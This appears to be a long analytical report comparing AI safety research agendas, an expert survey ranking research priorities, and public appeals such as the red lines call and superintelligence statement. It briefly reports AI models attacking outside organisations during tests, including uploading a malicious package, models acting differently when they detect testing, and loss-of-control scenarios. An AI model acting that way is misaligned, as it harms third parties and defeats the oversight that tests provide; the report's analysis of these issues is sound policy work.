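The evidence best fits the view that Chinese concern about AI safety is real but ranks below economic growth and political control. The government wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee, who works for an American think tank focused on competition with China, argues that the people worried about loss of control have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), many Chinese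 people also find warnings of an AI apocalypse remote and Western, and trust the state to shut down a rogue system.

Observers at the 2026 conference disagreed about how fast this is changing. Triolo saw a major change in a year and quoted a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin heard from his contacts that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as following rules and rarely make loss of control a priority, and that regulators care most about political content. Both may be right, since Triolo spent more time on the institutes that study safety and Graylin on the companies and regulators. Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip exports make safety worse by leaving developers less computing power for testing. Chinese companies stand to gain from that argument, but tests do need computing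 power.

### What evidence would settle it?

| Evidence | What it would suggest | How much exists |
|---|---|---|
| Records showing that officials adopted a particular proposal from the scientists | The scientists changed policy | Little: similar wording and some appointments |
| Warnings about loss of control in domestic rules and closed meetings | The concern is more than diplomacy | A fair amount since 2024 |
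| Compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities before release | The concern affects what developers do | Little: China places only modest duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| A decision to delay a valuable model or slow adoption for safety reasons | Safety can outrank growth | No clear case |

Export controls may not be an example of the last kind. In July 2026 the press reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and new controls were in place by late October. Arcesati noted in July that the government might have been worried about losing its technology, which would be a reason to restrict exports even if the models were safe.

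A national AI law would be a better test. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the State Council suspend the development or use of AI that poses extreme risks. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports, but at the end of that year legislators were not treating a comprehensive law as urgent.

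## How do other expert agendas and appeals compare?

Many of the scientists behind the Singapore Consensus and the International Dialogues also wrote or signed other research agendas and appeals for governments or companies to act. For example, at least six of the eight academics who planned the 2025 Singapore meeting also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Because of this overlap, the number of documents makes support look wider than it is.

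### A survey that ranks research

The Singapore Consensus lists its priorities without ranking them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked research priorities in *Expert Survey*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. (Joe O'Brien is not the O'Brien who led the experiment on filtering training data.) They split technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew well. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025.

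Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien's team multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

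The table shows the top five and bottom three of the 76 areas that had enough ratings. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
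| 3 | Testing whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Theory of why oversized models still learn well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Theory of the hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
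| 76 | Theory of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Respondents favoured practical work that would reveal dangers early. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous abilities, while the mathematical theory of machine learning came last. However, the questions favoured quick results, which theory rarely produces within two years.

The exact order means little. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, its promise score would have been 4.67 × 4.25 ≈ 19.8, and it would have come third. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, mostly their own, so the ranking partly reflects how enthusiastic different groups of specialists are about their work.

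Results with more raters are more reliable. Sixteen people rated research on detecting a model's hidden or unmeasured abilities, and they agreed closely that it was important (4.38) and tractable (4.25). This supports the Singapore Consensus's emphasis on measurement. Respondents were less hopeful about some of the safeguards it recommends. Protection against tampering ranked 48th and formal verification 54th, and respondents disagreed most about building AI with a verifiable design.

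Some areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to models, for example, got 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Most of these areas belong to computer security, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that funders plan larger, multi-year programmes for them.

The other 29 areas had too few ratings to be included. They include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, probably because few respondents worked on those subjects. The survey can't show that these areas matter less. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research also had too few ratings, although the following year more than a thousand company employees signed a warning about the danger of such automation.

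### What two developers and the British institute planned to study

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute all published research plans in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's alignment team recommended problems for outside researchers, including better tests of models' abilities and values, monitoring, resistance to jailbreaks and ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The Singapore Consensus also covers all of these topics.

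Google DeepMind described its approach to AI that could match skilled people at a wide range of mental work. It named four sources of danger: misuse, misaligned models, honest mistakes, and structural risks that arise when many people and systems interact. It concentrated on misuse and misalignment. To address misalignment, it planned to train models to behave well, then monitor and restrict them in case the training failed.

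The British institute's agenda was broader. Besides safeguards and alignment, it covered criminal uses of AI, AI's influence on people's beliefs and behaviour, and society's ability to cope with failures. A government has to deal with those problems no matter who built the model, but a developer can more easily leave them to others.

The plans overlap most on AI control, safety measures meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. The non-profit Redwood Research developed the approach, and O'Brien and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and staff of the British institute had endorsed it. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey ranked it 15th.

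Both companies assumed they would keep building more powerful models. The Singapore Consensus does not address whether companies should do so, because it excludes policy. Most of the appeals of 2025 and 2026 were about what governments and companies should do, including whether to stop building such models.

### Two general calls for action

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president is Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, a few days before the governments' summit there. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action addressed to lawmakers, academics and the public, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account by SRI, a research institute at the University of Toronto. The association recommended international cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research.

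In *IASEAI '25* (2025), a sympathetic delegate from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote that the conference had mostly brought together people already committed to AI safety and that the debate had to include sceptics of regulation. Within days, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which required far less than binding standards.

In July 2025 a group of biologists, AI researchers and security experts warned about AI's effect on biological weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published their *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. The 43 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, the Harvard geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, and employees of Anthropic and of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order.

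The biosecurity statement describes two main dangers. AI could help more people cause harm by giving them knowledge they lack, and it could help experts design pathogens worse than any found in nature. These dangers call for different safeguards. A chatbot that refuses dangerous questions may stop a beginner, but it does little to stop a specialist who has protein-design software. The Singapore Consensus covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes many of these design tools, so the biosecurity statement addresses risks that the Consensus leaves out.

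The statement's request was much vaguer than its warning. The signatories asked governments, companies, universities, philanthropists and civil society to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches", and NTI published recommended actions separately. Keeping the request general probably made it easier for people from companies to sign. Bengio and Yao signed more specific demands in London nine months later, including compulsory screening of DNA orders.

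### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The red lines campaign began on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people had signed, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The list later grew to over 300 people and 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

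The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its organisers argued in their launch release that separate national rules could not manage a technology that crosses borders.

The campaign does not endorse any particular lines. It leaves that to scientists and diplomats, and offers examples of two kinds:

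- Limits on how people use AI, such as bans on letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, on mass surveillance, and on systems that pretend to be human.
- Limits on what AI systems can do, such as bans on systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down.

The limits on AI systems resemble the red lines that the scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. The limits on use go further, because several would restrict governments and armies. The organisers left the choice of lines open, so they could attract people who worry about child safety as well as people who worry about extinction. But nobody knows how many supporters would still back the call if governments had to choose only five lines.

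Sceptics may doubt that rival countries would agree or keep their word. The organisers answer that the Cold War powers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and to ban biological ones, and that inspectors have since overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. These examples show that rivals can sign treaties, but they are weaker evidence that treaties can be enforced. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. Inspecting AI would also be harder than counting barrels and shells of chemical weapons, because inspectors would have to establish what a model would do in situations they had not tested.

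The organisers also cite a non-binding 2021 UNESCO recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, which all 193 member states adopted. Its adoption suggests that states agree readily when nobody can enforce their promises, and the campaign wants to correct this lack of enforcement.

Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the American government rejected global governance of AI, which was close to a reply. The organisers nevertheless list Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with his Paris speech or with Kratsios's.

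By spring 2026 the campaign had involved diplomats from over 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries. The organisers report that the same six dangers came up "independently" at each one:

- help with weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

This shortlist is useful, but the workshops were not really independent because the same campaign ran them all. The organisers' plan for the end of 2026 was also more modest than their public demand. They hoped for a UN resolution or a ministerial statement to start negotiations, which would fall far short of an agreement with working enforcement.

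### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a shorter and more radical text, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

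The best-known earlier appeal, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, asked only that the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, a request compatible with almost any policy. The 2025 appeal asked for a specific measure and drew more signatures, over 50,000 according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The early signatories were politically diverse. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell alongside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Most of them are not AI experts, but the second condition concerns public consent, and they have as much right to speak about that as a computer scientist does.

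The institute released a poll of Americans at the same time. In it, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because the other 95% may include people who were unsure or wanted smaller changes. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for the statement.

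Signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Which description fits better depends on how soon the conditions could be met. The prohibition works like the approval process for a new drug if scientists are likely to find a safe design within a few years, but it is a ban in practice if they are not.

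The wording also leaves open who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. Researchers disagree deeply about AI's dangers, so a determined minority might keep the prohibition in place for decades. Supporters can answer that a technology with a real chance of killing everyone is worth delaying that long, but opponents can reply that nobody can prove a system safe without building something close to it.

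### What a prohibition would involve

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked out the practical details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone can use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation:

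| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. The coalition would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

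Limits on computation would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. The treaty would therefore also restrict some research. This restriction is the part of the treaty that conflicts most with ordinary scientific practice, because officials would have to decide which machine learning research brings superintelligence closer.

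Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and some governments could abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they think developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem in time, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would judge the treaty very differently. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

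### Company employees and Nobel laureates in July 2026

The appeals of 2025 came mainly from outside the leading AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 29 July 2026, employees of those companies warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

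The number of signatories has since grown from 1,171 to 1,386. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg; and Dawn Song, who works at Meta and is on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee. Their signatures are stronger evidence of concern inside the industry than the few company names on earlier appeals, because these insiders know how fast their unreleased systems are improving and the measure they want might one day slow their own work.

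They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Their request is therefore partly a research agenda, and it overlaps with work on verification that rival countries might share. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, calls the request vague. The request specifies no tools, budget or deadline, and leaves open who would decide when to use the tools.

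The signatories' comments show how much their views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down a "deadly race". John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to make it widely known that coordination might be needed, and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

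Two weeks earlier, Nobel laureates and other experts had issued the Rome Declaration after a three-day conference at the Vatican. More than 200 people attended, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like the company employees, they were worried about AI that improves itself, and they wanted to prevent fully automated self-improvement unless people could monitor it and halt it if necessary. They also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and for new talks on nuclear disarmament.

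The declaration's effect depends heavily on how governments interpret the word "reckless". The American and Chinese presidents had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still influence such a decision by interpreting radar data or recommending targets, and a government could describe almost any such use as careful. Clarke reports that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called the declaration a useful starting point whose value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules.

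### The summer's break-ins and the October letter

By then, AI models had begun breaking into real computer systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models attacked outside organisations. Its testers had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

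Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The incidents show how a model that believes it is being tested can cause real harm.

In October, 420 scientists responded with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). Besides Bengio and other AI researchers, they include prominent specialists in computer security, such as Dan Boneh of Stanford and David Basin of ETH Zurich. They made three recommendations:

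1. Organisations that build, use or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them securely, and should begin by disconnecting them from the internet.
2. An international body should set standards for safely giving such models more access, and keep a record of containment failures.
3. Organisations must report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

These are the most practical demands in any of the appeals, because a company could disconnect its test machines without a treaty or a scientific breakthrough. In early 2025, the specialists who answered O'Brien's survey had already rated isolating computing environments as highly important (4.57), though they were less sure that $10 million would bring much progress (3.43). Complete disconnection is simple in principle, but letting an agent do useful work online while preventing it from doing harm is much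 harder, and the signatories want more research on it.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of an existential risk, according to Reuters. The signatories partly agree, writing that the break-ins could be seen as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" but also showed a need for models whose behaviour is easier to predict. Both sides could support stronger containment while disagreeing about whether it would be enough for more capable models.

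Officials were less receptive to a new body. Four days before the letter appeared, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal enforcement. The letter's signatories wanted companies to report failures even when it didn't suit them, which a voluntary accord cannot guarantee.

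### Where the documents agree and differ

The table compares the Singapore Consensus with the specialist survey and the appeals. The campaign's organisers suggested the examples of red lines as possibilities, and its signatories did not demand them.

| Problem | Singapore Consensus | Specialist survey | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | More valid tests that are harder to game | Six of the top ten areas | Enforceable limits would depend on such tests, but few appeals ask for research on them |
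| Loss of control | Research on oversight, containment and the likelihood of a loss | Monitoring agents ranked 4th | Red lines call: a possible ban on AI that nobody can shut down. Superintelligence statement: prohibition until it is safe |
| Biological misuse | Data filtering, DNA screening and preparation for outbreaks | Tests for weapons risks ranked 2nd | Biosecurity statement: guardrails, without details |
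| Cyberattacks by AI | Sandboxes, monitoring and faster repair of software | Tests of cyber abilities ranked 5th | October letter: disconnect such models at first, and report failures |
| AI that automates AI research | Measure how far companies rely on it | Too few ratings | *Pacing the Frontier*: tools to slow it. Rome Declaration: none without the means to monitor and halt it |
| Harm to society | Field tests, and research on deepfakes, jobs and mental health | Too few ratings on fairness, privacy and ethics | Red lines call: possible bans on mass surveillance and on manipulating children |
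| Who can stop a developer | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | A treaty, an international body or national governments |

The documents mostly agree on the dangers. They differ over what to do while the research is unfinished, and especially over who should have veto power. But the appeals also depend on the research. Governments cannot enforce a red line against self-replication until testers can tell whether a model can copy itself, and they cannot lift a ban on superintelligence until scientists know how to make superintelligence safe.

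### Why sign one and refuse the other?

Contributors to a research agenda accept that some problems are unsolved and worth studying. People who sign an appeal usually also accept that the danger justifies action now, that the proposed measure would work, and that some authority should have the power to impose it. A scientist might want better tests for deception but think that a ban on superintelligence would be unenforceable, or would give the lead to whichever country cheated. Company employees who call for a prohibition may also be asking for their own project to be shut down.

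Other people have reason to sign an appeal but not a research agenda. Some think that governments already know enough to act, and may see a long list of open questions as an excuse for delay. In 2023 the executive committee of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, wrote that "we already have tools to help build a safer technological future" and asked policymakers to use them. More than 250 members of its community signed the statement. Civil society groups at the Bletchley summit also asked for regulation of well-established harms (AI Now Institute, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*).

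One of O'Brien's respondents worried that work on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could help developers make models more capable. Scher and colleagues think alignment research is too immature to succeed before someone builds superintelligence, so they don't see more research without a halt as a solution.

Some scientists support both safety research and limits on AI because limits could give researchers the time they need. Tegmark helped plan the Singapore meeting in April 2025, where he worked with staff from OpenAI and Anthropic on a list of open problems. Six months later, his institute launched a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, which OpenAI was openly trying to build.

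## Does consensus mean that scientists agree?

Scientists who endorse a consensus statement may agree that a problem deserves research, that it matters more than other problems, that the danger is of a certain size, or that governments should respond in a certain way. They can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. Someone who sees a 1% chance of AI escaping human control and someone who sees a 50% chance can both want better ways to detect it, but they will probably disagree about whether to stop building more powerful models.

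### Which problems deserve research?

The Singapore Consensus is good evidence that people with very different aims think its topics are worth studying. The 2025 contributors include Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are trying to build it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report "a high level of agreement" on priorities. But they don't publish a count of objections, and contributors had little reason to oppose one more topic on a long list.

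Some of the agreement may be only in wording. In the 2025 edition, Tegmark and colleagues point out that researchers define "alignment" in incompatible ways, and they claim no authority for their own definitions. They add that scientists do not know what goals today's systems have, if any, so alignment research mostly deals with behaviour. Two contributors could therefore both support "alignment research" while one means getting a chatbot to follow instructions and the other means giving a superhuman system the right goals.

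### Which problems come first?

Neither edition ranks its topics. Tegmark's team recommend the Delphi method, in which experts are questioned repeatedly, for assessing AI risks, but they do not report using it on their own priorities.

The 2026 edition goes a little further. Its note for policymakers lists the research that "experts judge most urgent" in each of seven policy areas, and five more directions that matter in all seven. But it doesn't compare the areas, so a funder who can fund only one project cannot tell whether to choose DNA screening or ways of checking AI supervisors. Bengio's team do not explain how they established what experts judged most urgent, and they admit that contributors disagree about how to prioritise the research.

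The scientists at the International Dialogues did not rank their red lines either. They came closest in London, where they put cyberattacks ahead of biological misuse because they expected cyberattacks to come sooner.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) took a more formal approach, using the Delphi method with 272 experts. However, it assessed risks, and the worst risk is not always the best target for research, because there may be no known way to make progress on it. The specialist survey by O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by asking about importance and tractability separately.

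Priorities also vary between groups. Tanner and colleagues describe consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions before an international meeting in 2026. Most groups put safety first, but governments put capacity-building first.

### How large is the risk?

Tegmark and colleagues write that there is a "lack of expert consensus on the likelihood of loss of control scenarios". They quote the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that some experts consider loss of control within several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Tegmark's team sees this disagreement as a reason for more research.

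The 2026 edition's section on loss of control omits that passage. Instead, Bengio and colleagues report "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon spread online like an invasive species. They also describe assessing these risks as more prediction than empirical science. They present no evidence that the experts who disagreed a year earlier now agree.

Most of the International Dialogues' statements use the word "may" when describing the risk, so people with very different estimates can sign them. In Oxford the signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk", and in Beijing they used similar wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from three scientists who signed the Shanghai statement: above 80% for Dan Hendrycks, 20% for Yoshua Bengio and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton. These figures are not strictly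 comparable, because some people mean human extinction and others mean a permanent loss of power, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

According to the text from IDAIS, the Venice signatories acknowledged that "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines", six months after the Beijing meeting proposed five red lines. In London the scientists finally committed to a forecast, but it was about cyberattacks, not loss of control.

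### What should governments do?

The International Dialogues show clearer agreement on policy than the Singapore Consensus does, because people signed specific demands, though that agreement extends only to those who signed.

The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research, but the 2026 edition ends with several opinions about policy. Bengio and colleagues write that technical solutions are "far from sufficient" without robust policies, that treating AI as a race between great powers harms every country, and that governments should get developers to disclose more. Many contributors probably share these opinions, but being listed as a contributor does not show that they do.

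Even with a shared research programme, political choices would remain. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to work together to make AI safety verifiable. A Tsinghua University researcher with the same name contributed to the 2025 edition. Dong calls it naive to expect verification to remove all politics from technology, and gives the question of where to draw red lines as an example. Scientists can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability but disagree about how much of it to allow.

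### The same people in Singapore and Shanghai

Two statements from separate groups would be stronger evidence than two from the same people. The lists of names published by IDAIS and in the 2025 edition show that 15 of the 32 Shanghai signatories had also contributed to the Singapore Consensus:

- **Members of Singapore's planning committee:** Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin
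- **Other contributors:** Adam Gleave, Fynn Heide, Dan Hendrycks, Lu Chaochao, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Benjamin Prud'homme, Saad Siddiqui, Robert Trager, Brian Tse and Xu Wei

The match for Xu Wei is based on name and university. Six more Singapore contributors, including Dawn Song of the planning committee, had signed at least one of the three earlier dialogue statements.

The 15 people named in both documents make up nearly half of the Shanghai statement's signatories but only about one in eight of the roughly 113 people on the Singapore Consensus list. Together, the two documents name about 130 people. Most of the Singapore contributors who did not sign in Shanghai were probably not at that meeting, so their missing signatures do not show that they disagreed.

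The people on both lists were unusually influential, since they held five of the eight seats on the committee that planned the Singapore meeting. The two projects were even closer by 2026. At least 13 Shanghai signatories are on the list for the 2026 edition, including seven of the 14 members of its steering committee.

The *International AI Safety Report* is not an independent check on them either, because Bengio chairs it and Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang were senior advisers on its second edition. Where the three documents agree, it may be because the evidence is strong, but it may also be because many of the same people worked on all of them. The overlap does show that at least 15 people saw no conflict between a neutral research agenda and firm political demands.

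### Who was not there?

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors from only some parts of the world drafted the 2026 edition, and that they wrote it in English. The 2025 list has one person from an institution in Latin America and none from institutions in Africa or India. India's IT ministry joined in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* drew on a wider range of countries. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda were among those whose governments nominated members of its advisory panel.

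Several of the best-known critics of warnings about AI catastrophe are also missing from both Singapore lists. They include Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. The lists don't show whether the organisers invited them. Their absence makes it harder to treat agreement among the contributors as agreement among AI scientists in general.

### What do other AI researchers think?

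The largest survey on the subject suggests that concern is widespread but estimates vary greatly. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

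The gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% shows how divided the researchers were. The typical researcher saw a small chance of disaster, but a large minority saw a substantial one. At least half answered 5% or less, so the upper half of the answers must have averaged at least 27.4% (2 × 16.2 − 5) to bring the overall mean to 16.2%.

The survey had a response rate of 15%, so its results could mislead if worried researchers were more likely to reply. It also predates the models of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed many minds. Still, it reached far more people outside the safety field than any of the signed statements did.

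Who attends a meeting can strongly affect the views expressed there. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question similar to one put to researchers, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The organisers had changed the question slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, but they thought the difference also reflected who had chosen to attend. People who accept an invitation to a closed meeting on AI safety may likewise be more worried than their colleagues.

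A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it. The survey's results fit both explanations, so they don't justify dismissing the less worried experts as ignorant or the more worried ones as biased.

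Experts also disagree about the speed of progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that members of a forecasting panel gave, on average, a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader objected that this summary misreported what the panel had been asked.

### LeCun: engineers will solve this as they go

LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. He thinks it is premature to worry about controlling superhuman machines when no one yet knows how to build them.

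Supporters of the Singapore Consensus can accept much of this, since most of the document lists engineering problems. Their best reply is that there may not be time to solve them step by step. In the London statement, published by Tsinghua AIR, the signatories wrote that AI systems could already do coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. Nobody can recall an open-weight model the way airlines can ground a faulty plane. Engineers also learn from tests, but some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

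This reply is a convincing argument for doing the research now, because if LeCun is wrong, developers may get few chances to correct the mistake. It does not show that his estimate is too low, since he could be right that developers will fix the serious faults in time.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to treating AI as a potential superintelligence. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly. They think ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on access can keep people in control. They would rather make society more resilient than take drastic measures, such as allowing only a few companies to have powerful models,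 which they warn would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus moved closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on societal resilience by making it one of its main areas. The ten principles for AI agents are also mostly ordinary controls of the kind they favour. Kapoor was a writer of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and Narayanan was a senior adviser, according to Bengio and colleagues. They can help describe the evidence without sharing the chair's view of the danger.

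Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with the organisers about how much protection slow adoption provides. The organisers could answer that attackers can use AI against hospitals and banks that have not adopted it themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use AI too. The 2026 edition has some evidence for each side. It reports that AI agents are spreading very rapidly, but also that doubts about their reliability and security are holding back adoption.

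### Gebru and Bender: present harms come first

Other scholars think talk of future catastrophe distracts from the people AI already harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors responded that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the choices of the people and companies that deploy it. They asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

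The Singapore organisers have a good answer to criticism of their choice of subjects. One of the seven policy areas in the 2026 edition covers child safety and image-based abuse, and another covers mental health and consumer protection. Bengio and colleagues also call research on AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized". Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit known for its work on such harms, contributed to both editions.

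Their answer is weaker on the question of power. The Consensus omits the labour and accountability rules that Gebru and Bender wanted, and many of the specialised systems that companies use to screen job applicants and police use to match faces. The organisers of the International Dialogues can reply more simply that they set up the meetings to deal with extreme risks. Dividing the work this way is reasonable only if somebody else has the money and influence to deal with the other risks.

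### What would a stricter method look like?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, is the best-known model for assessing scientific evidence for governments. The table compares it with the two closest AI documents.

| | Singapore Consensus, 2026 edition | *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People the organisers invite | An independent writing team, with an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies | Authors whom the IPCC's scientific leaders select, mostly from government nominations |
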